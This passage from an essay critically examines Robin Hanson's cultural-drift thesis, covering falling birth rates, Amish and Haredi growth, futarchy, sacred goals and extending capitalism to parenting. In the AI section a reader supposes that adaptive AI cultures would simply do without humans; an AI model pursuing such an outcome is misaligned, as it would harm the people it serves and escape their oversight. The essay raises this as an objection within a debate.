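Readers of Overcoming Bias dispute several of these claims. One thinks variety is already recovering, because China has risen, the United States has pulled back from the world and the internet has split into separate communities. Another notes that Europe's elites were also very similar under Rome and the Catholic Church, and later diverged. In what appears to be his reply, Hanson accepts that such trends fluctuate, but says the move towards one world culture over the centuries is hard to miss.

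Another reader argues that ideas compete by spreading from mind to mind, and points out that slavery went out of fashion with few deaths. So selection among ideas could be intense even when no culture dies. Hanson can answer that ideas may spread quickly and still harm the people who adopt them. But then weak selection may not be the problem. A commenter on Overcoming Bias writes, "It's selection, not drift," and argues that culture is adapting well, but not for our benefit. If so, stronger selection could make things worse unless it favoured the right things.

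### Falling birth rates and who inherits

Low fertility is the most visible evidence for Hanson's diagnosis. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan's essay about the interview, reports that the United Nations expects the world's population to peak around 2080 and then slowly decline. If women averaged 1.5 children each and a stable population needed 2.1, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and the fifth generation after the original would be less than a fifth of its size.

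A falling birth rate shows that a rich culture can fail to replace its members, but it doesn't show that Hanson's four conditions are the cause. Contraception and city life might have reduced family sizes even in a world of many small cultures. Some insular groups in rich countries still have large families, which is better evidence for Hanson because it suggests that norms matter as well as wealth.

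Hanson's claim that innovation will stop is more doubtful. It rests partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd, who studies cultural evolution, thinks specialized institutions have made innovation much less sensitive to population, and says he would worry more if only 100,000 people were left. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. No modern economy's population has fallen for centuries, so neither view has been tested directly.

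If the decline comes, Hanson expects something like the fall of Rome, with insular, high-fertility groups inheriting what remains. His examples are the Amish and Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews. If the 400,000 or so Amish kept multiplying at their present rate, they would number about 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. He compares them to the early Christians, who by his account doubled every 20 years for three centuries and then discarded much of Roman culture.

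Hanson calls the Amish and Haredim good people who keep their promises and help their neighbours. But he thinks they don't value open intellectual inquiry, which is what he values most in his own culture. He fears that democracy and gender equality would also be lost, and he imagines them hunting down hidden USB drives of our music as satanic objects. In time they might grow rich, merge into a single culture and decline as well.

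Several readers call this a naive extrapolation. Someone who seems to be Hanson replies that he doesn't consider it very likely, only more likely than any other specific scenario. That is a weak defence, because the most likely of a thousand scenarios can still be improbable. Ivan suggests that high-fertility groups might keep losing members to the mainstream and so sustain the mainstream indefinitely. Hanson answers that this works only while there is a large, attractive civilization to join, with universities, for example, that people who leave the Amish can attend.

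### What steering would require

In *The End Of Culture*, Hanson proposes that people learn to manage culture, adopt more competent governments and come to value adaptation. He favors this over restarting cultural evolution by letting society collapse into poverty or by splitting the world into many isolated cultures.

Hanson would begin with companies. He thinks they now lose value mainly because their cultures decay, so anyone who learned to prevent this could make a lot of money and might then try it on a larger scale. A reader who has worked with many companies doubts it is that easy, and says building a new company is almost always easier than repairing an old one's culture. A nation's culture would presumably be even harder to repair, since a nation can't choose or dismiss its members.

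Hanson favours futarchy, a form of government he invented in which people choose a measurable goal and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve it. Overcoming Bias' *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* says that futarchy is only now being tested in small trials, 25 years after he proposed it. He doubts that existing governments could steer culture. He says that China's leaders know low fertility is a problem and have strong powers, but have done nothing on the necessary scale.

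Changing values is the hardest part. One option is to set up markets that estimate how well a small group will do in a few centuries, and to make its leaders' jobs depend on the estimate: "Reward if rise, fire if fall." Suppose the estimate for a town rose when its leaders offered cheap housing to young families and fell when they let teenagers stay in school longer. The leaders would have a strong reason to keep the first policy and drop the second, even if the teenagers were learning a lot.

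Few people care about their group's adaptive success, so Hanson also suggests that a large society could instead treat some concrete achievement as sacred, such as having a million people living in space or making people immortal. He chose these goals because a declining civilization would struggle to reach them. People who held such a goal sacred would be proud to sacrifice for it and ashamed to abandon it.

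Another option is to extend capitalism to the rest of life. Hanson thinks capitalism caused much of the drift by changing the areas it controlled too fast for everything else to keep up. Overcoming Bias' *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary* proposes giving parents a share of the taxes their children will later pay. Parents could sell this share, and he expects investors and boarding schools to play a large part in raising the children. Companies might also govern towns. In the interview he goes further, saying that for-profit orphanages would produce plenty of children if they could sell them at 18. He acknowledges that this is slavery and that most people hate the idea, but he thinks it belongs on the list of options. The fact that the children would owe their existence to the scheme doesn't make it acceptable to sell them.

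A reader of Overcoming Bias objects that richer, more capitalist countries have fewer children, so capitalism looks more like a cause of low fertility than a remedy. Hanson could reply that this is because capitalism doesn't yet extend to parenting. Even so, investors would profit from children who paid a lot of tax, whether or not those children preserved anything Hanson values.

AI might make the programme unnecessary. Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* observes that people seem more willing to let capitalism run the world of AIs than their own, and competition there might produce adaptive cultures again. This could fail if people loved AIs enough to shield them from the market, or feared them enough to tie them to human culture. Hanson had doubted that cheap human-level AI would arrive before innovation collapsed, but recent progress in AI has made that doubt much harder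 to sustain. However, he told Ivan that AIs might all share one culture, which could then drift as ours does. One reader asks why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, since the obvious adaptation would be to do without humans. This is a serious objection for most people, though less so for someone who already counts AIs as descendants.

### Whether Hanson contradicts himself

Ivan asked Hanson why someone who had welcomed AI descendants was now so worried. Hanson said his priority was to avoid extinction and have something continue from us. In Info-Tech's podcast interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he says he doesn't place much importance on the future sharing all his values. "I just want us to get big," he says, and he wants many more people to live lives they find about as meaningful as people always have.

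If that is what he has always wanted, he may have changed his mind mainly about the facts. In the debates that Lantz paraphrases, his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances, and he thought people could keep adapting even if the economy doubled every year. Someone who believed that could leave values alone and still expect the lineage to flourish. He now thinks culture has failed to adapt even to today's much slower growth. He used to fear that people would stay in the solar system because they were afraid of change. In October 2026, he warned that civilizations might keep rising and falling indefinitely, which could also keep people there.

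Hanson now worries about future humans, but he still defends AI. In September 2026, two months after *The End Of Culture*, he published a post called "Don't Other AIs".

But a wish for the lineage to last doesn't explain why he minds the Amish inheriting the Earth. They are as human as he is, and by his own standard their success would show that selection was working. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk he gave in 2024, makes this objection. It says that although he urges people to look at culture from outside, all his specific worries come from inside his own culture. A reply that is evidently Hanson's concedes much of this, saying that we value things about our culture that very different cultures would lose, just as Romans who liked their culture had reason to prevent Christians from replacing it.

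This is a good reason, but it is the same one Grace gave him, that people have reason to preserve what they value. Someone who dreads AIs that care nothing for friendship is in the same position as Hanson when he dreads descendants who care nothing for open inquiry, so if her fear is parochial, his is too. He can say that he would save only a few things, whereas people who want no AIs at all are asking for too much. That is a reasonable point about feasibility, but it doesn't make her reason for caring any worse than his.

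His earlier appeal to descendants' freedom to choose is harder to defend. He now says that a futarchy would have to push people towards new norms, perhaps by taxing some behaviour or getting them to watch certain films, and that any working system would have to be less libertarian about culture. He could reply that people don't really choose their values under drift either, since they pick them up from whatever surrounds them, but that would imply that the freedom he once defended was never worth very much.

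### Adaptation as a goal

Hanson might deny that adaptation is just one preference among others. The replies on Overcoming Bias that seem to be his say that a lineage without adaptive behaviour soon dies out, so anyone with long-term goals for their lineage needs it. This is true, but needing something doesn't mean wanting as much of it as possible. A musician has to eat, but that doesn't mean she should spend her life eating. Given two lasting futures, one that kept music and one that grew faster but dropped it, a music lover would prefer the first. Leaders who gained whenever the forecast rose would have an incentive to choose the second.

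Steering towards adaptation fixes less in advance than choosing values directly, because later people could change their values as circumstances changed. It would still disadvantage any community content to stay small. Bostrom feared that competition would eliminate everything that didn't give a competitive advantage, and a government that pursued adaptation for its own sake could eliminate the same things deliberately.

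In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, Hanson lists 32 trends of recent centuries and asks readers which are probably maladaptive and which would be easy to reverse. The list includes more leisure and more democracy, less racism and sexism, and the abolition of slavery. He doesn't recommend reversing them all. But if adaptation were the only standard, we could object to slavery only if slave societies tended to die out. Anyone who would keep abolition even if it were maladaptive is judging cultures by another standard too.

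The word "adaptive" is also ambiguous. A reader of Overcoming Bias points out that it can describe a culture that spreads, a culture whose members have many children, or an AI that earns money for its owner. These meanings can conflict, as when a religion spreads quickly by recruiting adults but asks them to stay celibate. Somebody would have to decide whether such a religion counted as adaptive before there could be a market in adaptive success.

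The sacred goals raise a different worry. A leader who urged people to revere space settlement mainly to prevent their civilization's decline would be like Lewis's poultry-keepers, who teach a creed because it is useful. Hanson at least explains his reasons in public, and he would like people to settle space anyway.

### Who would steer

The psychologist B. F. Skinner anticipated Hanson in 1971, when he proposed developing a science that could design more adaptive cultures. The title of Hanson's post about him, *Skinner’s One Ring To Rule Culture*, alludes to Tolkien's ring of absolute power. A commenter on Overcoming Bias writes that Hanson seems more and more open to authoritarianism because he thinks the problem is so important. Another reader, responding to *The End Of Culture*, notes that a company can define its membership, leaders and objectives, whereas a modern society can't easily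 decide who is steering or which values count as adaptive.

Ivan said handing culture to a futarchy felt scary. Hanson agreed that it should, but said every alternative should feel just as scary, and that he would trust a futarchy more than a committee. The markets might well be better than a committee at identifying which policies work, but they wouldn't determine who picks the goal or what happens to people who reject it.

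A large state that steered everyone towards one goal would also worsen the loss of variety that Hanson considers part of the problem, and its mistakes would affect everyone. Small groups with separate markets would avoid both problems. But Hanson says all his approaches require a group to be fairly insulated from the norms of the wider world. Leaders whose jobs depended on their group's future size would have a reason to make leaving hard and to keep out ideas that might tempt members away. That would put open inquiry at risk, even though the proposal is an attempt to save it. Hanson could add open inquiry to the futarchy's goals, but he is wary of doing so because each extra goal makes collapse harder to prevent, and he would rather gamble that open inquiry survives.

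Another of his suggestions involves much less steering. He told Ivan that people should think of cults as the children of their culture and indulge them, and that society could pay for ten or a hundred times as many. Most would fail, but a few might find a lasting way of life that nobody had planned. People would have to tolerate neighbours whose views on marriage, death or democracy appalled them, and Hanson doubts they will. Children raised in the cults would also need a way to leave, which is hard to reconcile with the insularity he thinks a successful cult requires.
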